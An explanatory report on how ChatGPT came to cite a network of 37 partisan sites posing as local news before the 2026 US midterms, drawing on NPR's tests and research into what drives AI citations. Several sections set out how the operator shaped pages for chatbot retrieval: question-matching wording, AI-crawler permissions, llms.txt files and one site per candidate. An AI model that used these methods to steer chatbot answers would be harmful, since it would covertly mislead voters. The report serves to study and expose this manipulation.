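# The 37 pro-Democrat websites that ChatGPT cited before the 2026 US midterms

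## How ChatGPT finds and cites web pages, and what partisan sites posing as local news are

On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, the public radio network NPR reported that ChatGPT was citing websites that look like local news outlets and promote Democratic candidates. The sites belong to a network of 37 that the digital security firm VisionHeight identified. ChatGPT linked to at least one of the 37 in 19, or about half, of its answers to NPR's test questions, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's findings, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the network.

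A chatbot cites a web page by linking to it as a source for its answer. ChatGPT cited websites only a few weeks old in answers about congressional races, partly because of how it searches the web and partly because there are few other pages about many American elections.

### From a question to a citation

One of NPR's test questions was which candidates in the House race in Michigan's 4th District care about affordability. ChatGPT can draw on training and retrieval to answer such a question. Before OpenAI releases a language model, the program that writes ChatGPT's answers, it trains the model on an enormous body of text, and the model can then write about much of what that text contained. Training stops at some date, so it provides no information about a campaign that began later. Retrieval is the step in which a chatbot searches the web and reads pages before it answers.

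ChatGPT does not search the web for every question. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also start a search from a menu. Anyone can use the feature, even without signing in. A question about this year's candidates clearly calls for current information.

ChatGPT then typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, which it sends to outside search providers. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might start with the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after going through the first results, send a narrower one, "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names one such drug that the researcher hadn't mentioned. The queries can also include the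 user's approximate location and details that ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations. For the Michigan question, a plausible query would combine the district's number, the year and the word "affordability".

OpenAI publishes less about what happens to the results. Chen and Koudas, two University of Toronto researchers, measured it from outside the company in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). They put 651 questions about US home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 13 times over 11 days. They used the API, the interface programmers use to reach the model, because it returns the search queries and the list of pages found as well as the answer. A single search call sent about four queries and returned one combined, ranked list of pages. On average, the model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three.

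The model cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Part of this gap comes from reading order. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The ranking follows similarity in meaning more than shared words, but neither explains much of the order, and the researchers could not observe the other signals that determine it.

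A page's rank in an ordinary search engine is also a poor guide to whether ChatGPT will find it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search provider for workplace and school accounts. But Chen and Koudas found that 99% of the pages the model retrieved were missing from Bing's top 30 results for the same queries, and 97% were missing from Google's top 50. A site that few people would find through Google can therefore still appear under a ChatGPT answer.

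After retrieving the pages, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. OpenAI warns that these can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by just 15%, because the model had written new search queries each time.

All these figures come from a small model answering shopping questions, and the consumer app may behave differently from the API. The percentages may therefore not apply to questions about elections, though the general sequence matches OpenAI's description.

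Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 cited addresses, and the model's search had returned every one. But when the model mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named that brand either, so the mention came from training or at least had no visible support. By analogy, ChatGPT might name a well-known politician from training alone, but a link to one of the network's sites under its answer means that a search found the page.

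The dates also suggest that ChatGPT found the sites by searching the web. Bot Mutiny reports that registry and certificate data place the creation of all 37 sites on 15 September 2026, and NPR asked its questions on 22 and 23 October. Whoever set up the network (the operator, from here on) only needed the pages to turn up in a search and did not need to influence the training of any model.

Training still affects what a search finds. In the home internet study, the model included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it already recommended that brand without searching, and 11% of the time if it did not. A familiar incumbent may have a similar advantage. What the model says about an unknown challenger or city council candidate depends almost entirely on the search results.

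### Crawlers and robots.txt

Search providers can return only pages they have some record of. Those records come from crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages for a search index or an AI company. Website owners state which crawlers may visit which pages in a plain-text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994, according to webhosting.today's *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (2026). Anyone can open a site's robots.txt file in a browser, so outsiders can easily check how the owner treats AI companies' crawlers.

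The file is a request and has no means of keeping a crawler out. It works only where the company behind the crawler chooses to respect it. OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers do, and that they stop immediately where the file forbids access. Its technical documentation is more careful, because OpenAI sends out different programs for different jobs:

| Program | What it does | Does robots.txt apply? | What happens if a site blocks it |
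|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models | Yes | OpenAI treats the site's content as off limits for training |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search features | Yes | The site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare navigational link may remain |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens a page when a user's request calls for it | It "may not apply" | No effect on whether the site can appear in search |

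The first two settings are independent, so a newspaper that objects to training can block GPTBot, allow OAI-SearchBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. OpenAI's systems take about a day to register a change to the file. If an owner allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single visit for both training and search.

Unlike OpenAI's other crawlers, ChatGPT-User acts on a person's request, and OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to it for that reason. OpenAI's documentation had listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that robots.txt governs until the company changed the wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

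OAI-SearchBot is the crawler that matters for the network. OpenAI's help page says that for a website to be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, its owner must allow OAI-SearchBot and its hosting company must let the crawler's traffic through. These conditions are technical and don't concern who owns or funds the site. ChatGPT ranks results on multiple factors meant to favor relevant and reliable information, and OpenAI adds that "Placement is not guaranteed."

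Most website owners write no rules for AI crawlers. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample had them. By convention, a crawler may visit all of a site that has no rules, so an ordinary site is open to ChatGPT's search without its owner doing anything. Some owners also add an llms.txt file, which lists a site's contents for AI systems. This is part of what marketers call answer engine optimization, which means shaping web content so that chatbots find and cite it.

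### Partisan sites posing as local news

A partisan site posing as local news looks like a local newspaper but exists to promote a party or a candidate. Researchers and journalists often call such sites "pink slime". A food industry whistleblower first used the phrase for the processed scrap meat that producers mixed into hamburgers. Another whistleblower later applied it to the cheap automated journalism of Journatic, a company that supplied American newspapers with neighborhood stories. Some of those stories came from freelancers in the Philippines and ran under invented bylines.

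*Pink Slime*, a study from the Tow Center at Columbia Journalism School, gives the fullest definition of pink slime sites. Their content imitates independent local news, and they exist mainly to serve readers partisan material or launder somebody's reputation, without openness about intent, authorship, ownership and funding. An outlet that argues for one party and names its owners and backers falls outside the definition. So does a clickbait farm, which publishes junk to earn advertising money. The Tow Center also describes features that are common but not essential: software writes many of the articles, and any reporters often live far from the places they cover. Both progressive and conservative funders have paid for partisan local sites, though most of the pink slime sites the Tow Center counted belonged to one network with conservative ties.

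In practice, people use the label more loosely. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reported in July on Prism, a Michigan site that a faculty member at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, described as part of a growing pink slime network. The problem with Prism was invented pictures, including an AI-generated image of sheriff's deputies in a life raft rescuing people from a local flood, a rescue that never happened.

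The definition fits only part of the network that ChatGPT cited. By Bot Mutiny's account, NPR counted 10 "local news" sites among the 37, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. NPR described most of the 37 as openly partisan, though an openly partisan site can still hide who funds it.

### Why there is room for them

Sites of this kind imitate the look of local newspapers, which are disappearing. About 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, 40% fewer than in 2004, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), which draws on the annual count by Northwestern University's Medill School. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 papers closed. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 in a year, to 238. In the past year, 75 new outlets opened, far fewer than the number that closed. The surviving papers have also lost readers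 online. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) cites a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites.

Besides the closures, regional dailies no longer have the staff to cover campaigns far from their home cities in any depth, according to the Local News Initiative article. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A county can therefore have a newspaper and still get hardly any reporting on who is running for which office. In a poll that the advocacy group Free Press commissioned and described in *We Asked. You Answered*, 28% of adults said they felt "very well informed" when voting in local elections.

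It is less certain than people often assume that partisan imitations of local news fill the gap when newspapers close. The Brennan Center's *‘News Deserts’ Could Impact Midterm Elections* (2022) argued that websites disguised as local news move in. *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, by Evans, Guevara Fernández and colleagues, compared the browsing of millions of Microsoft Edge users inside and outside counties without local news, and found little evidence that those in news deserts visit more low-quality sites. This counts against the idea that people who lose their newspaper turn to the imitations on their own. The finding applies less to chatbots, because when someone asks ChatGPT about a candidate, its search chooses from the pages that exist, and the person need never have heard of the site.

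Local elections are often thinly covered, meaning that few independent pages about them exist, so a new page has little competition for ChatGPT's citations. The Wolverine State Report, a site in the network, covered five candidates for city council in Michigan, and Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT cited it every time NPR asked about them. That is twice the rate in NPR's test as a whole, though it is based on only five candidates, with each question asked once.

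A second set of data from Chen and Koudas suggests why. They repeated their study with 55 questions about a niche market, small vendors of business software for architects and engineers. Without a search, the model behind ChatGPT named these firms for only 2% to 16% of the questions. When it did search, and a cited page from a third party named a vendor, the odds that ChatGPT's answer also named that vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher in the home internet market, where the brands are famous. A website's general authority was associated with more citations in the home internet market but not in the niche one. Nobody has run the same measurement on elections, but city council races are similar in that training gives the model little information about the candidates, and a new site has no well-established competitor.

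ChatGPT also cited a site from the network in response to a question about the race for Michigan's 4th District. This is harder to explain, because a competitive House seat attracts reporters and a good deal of money. But the question was about a single issue in that district, and even a race with plenty of coverage can have very few pages that answer such a question directly.

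## What the 37 sites contained and how often ChatGPT cited them

ChatGPT's answer about Michigan's 4th District linked to a page on a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site looked like a small regional news outlet, "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities." Bot Mutiny reports that NPR counted 16 stories on the site, all about the policy positions and state legislative record of Sean McCann, the Democrat running for the House seat.

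A real local paper might run 16 stories about a congressional candidate in one autumn, but it would also cover his opponent, the school board, or the county fair. The Beacon had no such coverage, yet its source code, which crawlers read and visitors normally do not see, labeled its articles as "news articles". Bot Mutiny mentions no false statements in the stories, but their setting is misleading because a reader would expect news about a region and find material about one man.

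### The rest of the network

VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, described the network in a blog post on 14 October 2026. NPR worked from the firm's list and reported several signs that the 37 sites share an operator, mainly their registration dates.

Bot Mutiny reports that each of the ten sites posing as local news has a counterpart that promotes the same Democrat with opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A search for McCann could therefore turn up a news story and an opinion piece from two outlets that seemed unconnected. If all ten opinion sites are among the 37, that leaves 17 others. The wider network promotes other candidates, mostly Democrats, for federal, state and local offices, and covers some nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

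Some of these sites cover a whole state and take their names from its nickname. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) mentions the Wolverine State Report in Michigan, the Peach State Bulletin in Georgia and the Tarheel State Report in North Carolina. A state usually has five or six sites, some styled as hard news and others as opinion pages, and they link to one another. A reader or chatbot that follows these links finds apparent confirmation that probably comes from the same operator.

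Much of the text is repetitive. Versions of one sentence appear hundreds of times, stating that a certain candidate "is the stronger choice" for voters who care about housing, taxes or another issue. Johnson found that the content resembled neither journalism nor anything a human reader would find coherent or compelling. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR gave a milder description, saying that most of the sites link to sources such as congressional voting records.

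The size of the network is uncertain. VisionHeight's blog post put the 37 sites in six states, but by the next day Nitsan Daniel, the firm's chief technology officer, had told Johnson that the operation spanned at least 14 states and 460 pages. The states include Arizona, Colorado, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The pages covered House races in at least seven of the states, and secretaries of state, statewide judicial posts and local offices elsewhere.

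Johnson gives a new count of 14 states but no new count of sites. Thirty-seven sites would average about six per state across the original six states, close to the usual five or six, but fewer than three across 14. Either VisionHeight had found more sites by then, or the additional states had only a site or two each. If all 460 pages were on the original 37 sites, each site would have about 12 on average, not far from the Beacon's 16 stories. NPR was still using the figure of 37 at the end of October, so if the operator had other sites, NPR's results may be missing citations of them.

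### NPR's test

Before NPR's test, there were examples of AI systems using the sites, but Johnson reports no published figure for how often they did so. VisionHeight had looked mostly at the AI answers in Google search. It had also confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, cited a Tarheel State Report page as the first source for one answer.

NPR drafted 37 questions and put each of them once to ChatGPT, to Google's chatbot Gemini and to Google search, on 22 and 23 October. It is a coincidence that the number of questions equals the number of sites. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

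| Tool | Questions | Times the network appeared | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 | 19 | 17 answers cited a site posing as local news, 2 cited a state-level site |
| Gemini | 37 | 0 | Gemini declined to answer 7 of the questions |
| Google search, first page of results | 37 | 0 | VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites there in early October |
| Google's AI Overview, the summary above the results | 37 searches | 0 | |

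An answer counted if it cited at least one article from the network, so the 19 may include answers that also linked to newspapers or official pages. If ChatGPT's election answers cite about three pages each, as those in Chen and Koudas's study did, a site from the network would often have been one of several sources.

None of the opinion sites appear in the breakdown, even though each promotes the same candidate as one of the ten sites posing as local news, which account for 17 of the 19 answers. ChatGPT's search may favor pages that look like news. The opinion articles, which mainly urge people to vote, may also have matched NPR's questions less well, or the sites posing as local news may have had more relevant pages. These numbers are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

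The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. Both received the same questions, and on 19 of them ChatGPT cited the network and Gemini did not. The reverse never happened. Gemini declined to answer seven questions, but even if all seven were among those 19, that would leave 12 that both answered and where only ChatGPT cited the network. If the two chatbots were equally likely to cite it, all 12 citations would come from the same chatbot about once in 2,000 tries.

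The result for Google is harder to interpret because it covers only two days, 22 and 23 October. VisionHeight's report showed that at least one of the sites had appeared earlier that month on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a long-established online encyclopedia of American elections. Google told NPR that it had acted against a policy violation in that case. The empty results may partly reflect that action, and a test three weeks earlier might have gone differently. ChatGPT was still citing the sites when NPR asked its questions, more than a week after VisionHeight published its findings.

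The five answers about Michigan city council candidates all cited the Wolverine State Report, but adding them to the 19 or to the 37 would be a mistake. Only two of the 19 answers cited a state-level site. If the Wolverine State Report counts as one, at least three of the five council answers must lie outside the 19, which would mean that NPR asked about the council candidates separately. If NPR classed the site with those posing as local news, some or all of the five could already be among the 19. Bot Mutiny's account is consistent with both possibilities.

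### How far the figures reach

Nineteen out of 37 is 51%. If NPR had drawn its questions at random from everything that voters ask about these races, its result would be reasonably compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 36% to 67% (the 95% interval). There were too few questions to give an estimate more precise than "about half".

But NPR wrote its questions rather than drawing them at random, and the interval does not account for how it chose them. Bot Mutiny quotes only one, about which House candidates in a district "care about affordability". Its wording closely matches the sentences that the sites repeat about one candidate and one issue. Asking for the names on the ballot or the latest polls would have led ChatGPT to different pages. If most of the 37 questions resembled the affordability one, 51% is probably higher than the rate for the questions that people in those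 districts asked.

The answers are probably not independent either. If the questions were spread over the ten House races, there were three or four per race, and ChatGPT would tend to find or miss the same site each time it searched for that race. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same race, the 37 answers would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 29% to 73%.

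The figure also doesn't describe ChatGPT's election answers in general, because the ten sites cover at most ten of the 435 House races. For nearly all the others, the network may have had no page for ChatGPT to find.

Another site, the Ballot Brief, is one that a man built with AI to influence how chatbots answer questions about the election. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The 22% is not directly comparable with the network's 51%, because *The Post* asked broader questions about the election, while NPR concentrated on competitive House races, including those that the network was built to cover. On a general set of questions, the network would almost certainly score much lower.

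The comparison is more useful for showing how chatbots differ. Copilot cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT did, so the large difference in how ChatGPT and Gemini treated the network is not surprising. The sources a chatbot cites can also change quickly. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, Werdmuller reports, but in *The Post*'s second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. NPR's main test covers two days, and the rate could have been quite different a week earlier or later.

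### One question, asked once or five times

NPR noted that it had submitted each query only once and that a chatbot can answer the same query very differently the next time. Tests by the States United Democracy Center, an organization that works on election administration, support this warning. The center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI failed to give complete and consistent answers to common voter questions.

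If NPR had run all 37 questions again, some of the 19 would probably have dropped out and some of the other 18 would have come in, but the total might have stayed near half. One run is not enough to determine how the citations are distributed across questions. ChatGPT might cite the network every time for half of the questions and never for the rest, or it might cite the network half of the time for every question. Either pattern would produce about 19 citations in one run. In the first case, voters in some districts would see the sites cited whenever they asked, and voters elsewhere never would. If the citations were instead spread evenly, anyone who asked a few times would probably see one of the sites cited.

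After OpenAI replied to NPR's questions, NPR ran a single query five more times, apparently the one about affordability in Michigan's 4th District. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, so the citation was repeatable for at least this query.

ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five repeat runs of this query, but five runs are too few to estimate the true citation rate precisely. If ChatGPT cites the Beacon with probability p, the chance of five citations in five runs is p to the fifth power. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.48, which is the lower end of an exact 95% interval. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 48% to 100%, though only barely at the low end. NPR probably chose to repeat this query because the Beacon had appeared in the original answer. If so, that answer should not count as a sixth success.

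The same calculation for the five council candidates again gives a lower bound of about 48%. However, those five answers were about different people, and all depended on one site, the Wolverine State Report. They are good evidence that ChatGPT could readily find that site when someone asked about a candidate the site covered, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for city council races in general.

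NPR counted links to the site as a whole, so ChatGPT could have cited a different one of its 16 stories each time. That may explain why five out of five looks unusually steady compared with the shifting citations in Chen and Koudas's study. A site that covers one candidate from many angles has several chances to match whatever queries ChatGPT writes.

### Whether ChatGPT adopted what the sites argued

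ChatGPT can cite a page without adopting the page's view of a candidate. In the original test, it put McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan." Bot Mutiny reports that when NPR repeated the query, all five answers cited the Beacon, but only some still described McCann that way.

The Beacon may still have influenced the verdict. Without it, McCann might have come first less often, or just as often on the strength of his own campaign website. NPR had no answers written without the Beacon to compare with. A researcher could test the effect by giving the model the same set of sources many times, adding the Beacon's articles in only half of the runs, and counting how often McCann came first in each half.

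ChatGPT's wording suggests one way the site could affect its answers without publishing anything false. When ChatGPT calls a plan the "most detailed published", it can compare only the pages that its search returns. Sixteen stories about McCann and his positions add to the published detail about him but not about his opponent. ChatGPT could therefore describe those pages accurately and still give a voter the wrong idea of which candidate had thought harder about the cost of living.

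The count of 19 includes every answer that cited one of the sites, regardless of what the answer concluded. An answer that cited a site for a candidate's voting record and then ranked someone else first would have counted the same as one that repeated the site's endorsement. Bot Mutiny describes how ChatGPT ranked the candidates only for the question about McCann. It does not report whether the candidate the site promoted came out ahead in the other 18 answers.

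## How the sites were built for chatbots, and what is known to work

Several features of the network's sites suit AI systems more than human readers. Bot Mutiny reports that the sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, that many of their articles were written as questions and answers, and that every site had an llms.txt file listing its articles. The Kalamazoo Beacon also labeled its stories as news in its source code, and each of the ten House candidates had dedicated sites. Marketers recommend some of these features to companies that want chatbots to cite them, but there is little evidence that they work. There is much better evidence for the simpler method of writing text that closely matches the question a person asks.

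Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that an answer cites a given page into three probabilities that multiply together:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

For a page to be cited, the chatbot must search the web, the search must return the page, and the model must select it as a source. Crawler permissions and llms.txt files mostly concern retrieval. An article's wording can affect both retrieval and selection.

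### Permission for AI crawlers

OpenAI recommends that sites allow its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, but a site with no crawler rules in its robots.txt file already does. Explicit permission gives OAI-SearchBot more access only if the site blocks crawlers in general.

Permission matters even less for ChatGPT-User, which opens a page when a user's request calls for it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on servers they controlled, gave AI services the addresses, and logged every request. ChatGPT-User fetched the pages without ever requesting robots.txt.

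Explicit permissions are also not unusual among sites with rules for AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, is the AI crawler most often blocked by name and also the one most often allowed by name. The network's long list of permissions suggests that the operator wanted AI companies to visit, but it does little to explain why ChatGPT cited the sites.

### llms.txt

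Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the company Answer.AI, proposed the llms.txt file in September 2024. Howard (2024) explains in *The /llms.txt file, v2* that web pages containing menus, ads and scripts are difficult to convert precisely into clean text. An llms.txt file gives the site's name, usually a short summary, and a list of links with notes. It uses Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with ordinary symbols. Howard expected AI systems to open the file while helping a user and then follow the links they needed. So far it has been used most in software documentation, where coding agents look up how a program works. Unlike robots.txt, the file doesn't allow or block anything.

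Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no such file. Every available count supports this. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports a text file at that address for 11.7% of a random sample of about five million sites that its crawler could reach. The Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, put the share at roughly 2% for 2025. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found the file on 28% of sites that use Ahrefs' analytics service, whose owners are probably more interested in search than most.

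A site can have the file without anyone having set out to attract chatbots. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of the files and traced 68% to templates. Wix, a service for building websites, generates one for every site it hosts and accounts for 41% of the total. A popular plugin for the publishing software WordPress writes files with no summary and a median of 138 links, much like a list of everything on the site. The network's files, which listed the sites' articles, could have come from a tool like this. Bot Mutiny does not report what software the operator used.

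It is also doubtful that ChatGPT's search reads the file. OpenAI publishes an llms.txt file for its own developer documentation, but its page about crawlers does not mention the format, and specification.website's */llms.txt* reports that no AI company discloses whether its crawlers read it. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Is OpenAI Crawling LLMs.txt Files?* (2025), one website owner's logs showed OpenAI requesting the file about every 15 minutes. But Ahrefs found from server logs that 97% of about 38,000 llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. Logs also can't show what OpenAI does with the file after its crawler downloads it.

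Google tells website owners in its guide to AI features in search that they don't need llms.txt because Google Search doesn't use it. However, Lighthouse, Google's tool for checking web pages, looks for the file in its tests for AI agents that operate a browser. According to Search Engine Journal, John Mueller of Google explained the difference by saying that the file is "not done for search" and is a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools.

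ChatGPT may be unable to read an llms.txt file that a server correctly labels as Markdown. Chen, Canini and colleagues served identical text under different format labels, and OpenAI's fetcher accepted it as plain text but rejected it as Markdown. Most of the llms.txt files in Common Crawl's sample were labeled as plain text, which avoids the problem. The test covered pages that the fetcher opened on request and doesn't show how OpenAI builds its search index.

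The most direct evidence on citations comes from SE Ranking, a search marketing software company. It compared 300,000 domains and found no connection between having an llms.txt file and how often AI systems cited the site, according to Search Engine Journal. Such a comparison could miss a small effect or one limited to new sites. But the network's sites had perhaps a dozen articles each, so a crawler could probably have found everything by following ordinary links.

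### The label in the source code

Websites usually tell search engines that a page is a news article through structured data, which describes the page in a standard vocabulary called schema.org. The description is often in a block of JSON-LD code that visitors don't see. Bot Mutiny does not say whether the Beacon used this kind of label. A search engine could use such a label to separate news from other pages before a chatbot reads any of them.

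The language model would probably not see a label in JSON-LD. Chen, Canini and colleagues hid unguessable codes in different parts of their test pages and asked AI services to repeat them. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned every code in the ordinary text and none in the JSON-LD blocks. The researchers infer that the services remove these blocks before the model reads the page. If the Beacon's label was in one, ChatGPT could have treated the site as a news outlet only because of what was visible, such as its name, self-description and the style of its stories.

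The test does not show whether the label helped the Beacon in OpenAI's search index, because the researchers supplied the page addresses and skipped the search. Google says its AI features need no special schema.org markup, although structured data can make a page eligible for a richer display in ordinary results.

### Questions and answers

Writing an article as questions and answers could help ChatGPT find it and use it. The headings may resemble the search queries that ChatGPT writes, and a short, direct answer is easy for the model to use. Chen and Koudas tested this format and structured data in their October 2026 study of what drives citations. They collected daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet service for 90 days, and examined 12,038 of the pages the chatbots cited.

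They compared pages in two ways. One comparison covered all websites together, with only the feature in question taken into account. The other compared each page only with pages on the same website and took the other features into account as well. The results were very different:

| Feature | Difference in citations across all websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of questions and answers | +18.1% | −3.4% |
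| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

The differences are all statistically significant when comparing websites, but none are when comparing pages within a website. Well-known sites use these features more and also get more citations for other reasons. Question-and-answer blocks, for instance, appear on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. A marketer who compares successful websites with unsuccessful ones will therefore conclude that the blocks work even if they have no effect.

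Within the same website, pages that matched the questions more closely still had more citations. When a page's best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to the questions, the page had 15.5% more citations overall and 9.5% more from ChatGPT. Pages with closer titles had 14.1% more citations overall, but the title made no difference for ChatGPT, probably because ChatGPT rewrites the question before it searches.

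These findings suggest that the network's articles gained more from their wording, which closely matched questions like NPR's about affordability, than from their layout. VisionHeight reported that the operator published articles in batches large enough to suggest the use of AI, which would make it easy to write a separate page for each issue.

In a larger study, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Over six months, they collected about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, using questions about the markets of 19 business software companies. They analyzed the features of about 10,000 cited pages and based their main results on 4,015 pages from 297 websites. Among pages on the same website, those with one standard deviation more word overlap with the full set of questions had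 about 30% more citations. Pages with a question-and-answer section had about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, which runs an answer engine optimization platform, so they have a commercial interest in showing that some form of optimization works. Fewer than 8% of the citations in their page analysis came from ChatGPT, and they warn that their estimates do not carry over to news without new tests. Still, their study and Chen and Koudas's covered different markets and found the same broad pattern, that matching the question matters and the standard checklist mostly does not.

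*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI systems don't cite some pages. It compares 949 pairs of pages in which a search had found both pages for the same question but the AI system cited only one. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question. Poor presentation accounted for only 5.4%. A language model made these diagnoses, and human reviewers agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 100.

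### Experiments that skipped the search

The idea that small changes to a page can win citations goes back to a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which introduced the term "generative engine optimization". According to Martinez, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways, for example by adding quotations or statistics, and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to words near the start.

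Adding quotations raised a page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. The common marketing claim that optimization increases visibility by "up to 40%" comes mainly from this result. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share to 17.7%. When a page gained share, the other four pages lost it. Citing sources more than doubled the share of a page in fifth place but reduced the share of a page in first place by 30%.

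The experiment gave the model every page directly, so the 41% doesn't measure whether a search would have found them. The experiment measured only the last of the three probabilities in Martinez's formula. A rewrite that raised this probability by 40% but cut the chance of retrieval by 30% would leave the page slightly worse off, because 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98.

Later experiments suggest that rewriting a page for chatbots may not help and can reduce its citations. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, included the search step. Rewriting only the main text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and reduced their final citations by 6%. C-SEO Bench, from 2025, tried a range of methods in different subject areas and found a significant improvement in only three of 54 combinations. None of the three involved answering questions, the task closest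 to NPR's test. Gains also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method.

In C-SEO Bench, moving a page higher in the list that the model read helped more than most of the rewrites. Chen and Koudas cite a recent benchmark in which most of the new methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page's rank in search results, remained effective. But conventional optimization aims mostly at Google, and ChatGPT rarely retrieves Google's top results. ChatGPT cited the network on days when it was absent from Google's first page, which is consistent with this.

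Chen and Koudas also estimated that, among pages on the same website, all the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations. How often a page appeared in ChatGPT's searches, and how often it ranked near the top, explained 32%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since ChatGPT cannot cite a page that its search did not return. The comparison shows that most of the selection happens before the model writes its answer.

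### A site for each candidate

Every page on a candidate's dedicated site is about that candidate, which could make the site a close match for queries that include the candidate's name. No study cited here has tested this arrangement, but research on websites' reputations suggests what its drawbacks may be.

The operator split the articles among new domains, which gave up any advantage an established site would have had. Moore and Dunne found that the website a page belonged to explained 32% of the variation in its citations. In Chen and Koudas's data, differences between websites explained 13% of the variation for home internet and 9% for little-known software vendors. If elections resemble the software market, using new domains would have put the network at only a small disadvantage.

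The sites' links to one another probably did not help them much in ChatGPT either. Chen and Koudas found that pages with more websites linking to them had more citations, but the association was about 34% per standard deviation for Gemini, which never cited the network, and 4% for ChatGPT. Being new was also not an obvious advantage. Half of the datable pages that ChatGPT cited in Moore and Dunne's data were more than eight months old, whereas the network's sites were about five weeks old when NPR asked its questions.

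### Thin coverage as the rival explanation

ChatGPT may have cited the sites mainly because they answered questions that local newspapers and voter guides had left unanswered, and the technical features may have mattered little. If so, pages without those features would have done just as well.

Tian and colleagues offer some indirect support. Some of the pages they tried to repair stayed uncited whatever they changed, because dominant competitors already covered the same ground. A site about a city council race may have no such competitor. They also found that generic rewriting rules could hurt pages on specialized topics. An earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues helps explain why a site's lack of reputation might not matter. Martinez reports that when sources contradicted each other, the language models in that experiment strongly favored text that addressed the question directly, often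 over signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

However, thin coverage alone does not lead to citations. In the niche software market that Chen and Koudas studied, ChatGPT cited something in 35% of its answers, about half the rate for home internet. When it searched, it cited 57% of the pages it ranked first, compared with 44% for home internet. Across the three chatbots, a title closer to the questions went with 26% more citations in the niche market and 14% more for home internet. So a page may benefit most when it matches the question and few others do. If so, the operator's choice of subjects and the lack of competition both helped the sites get cited.

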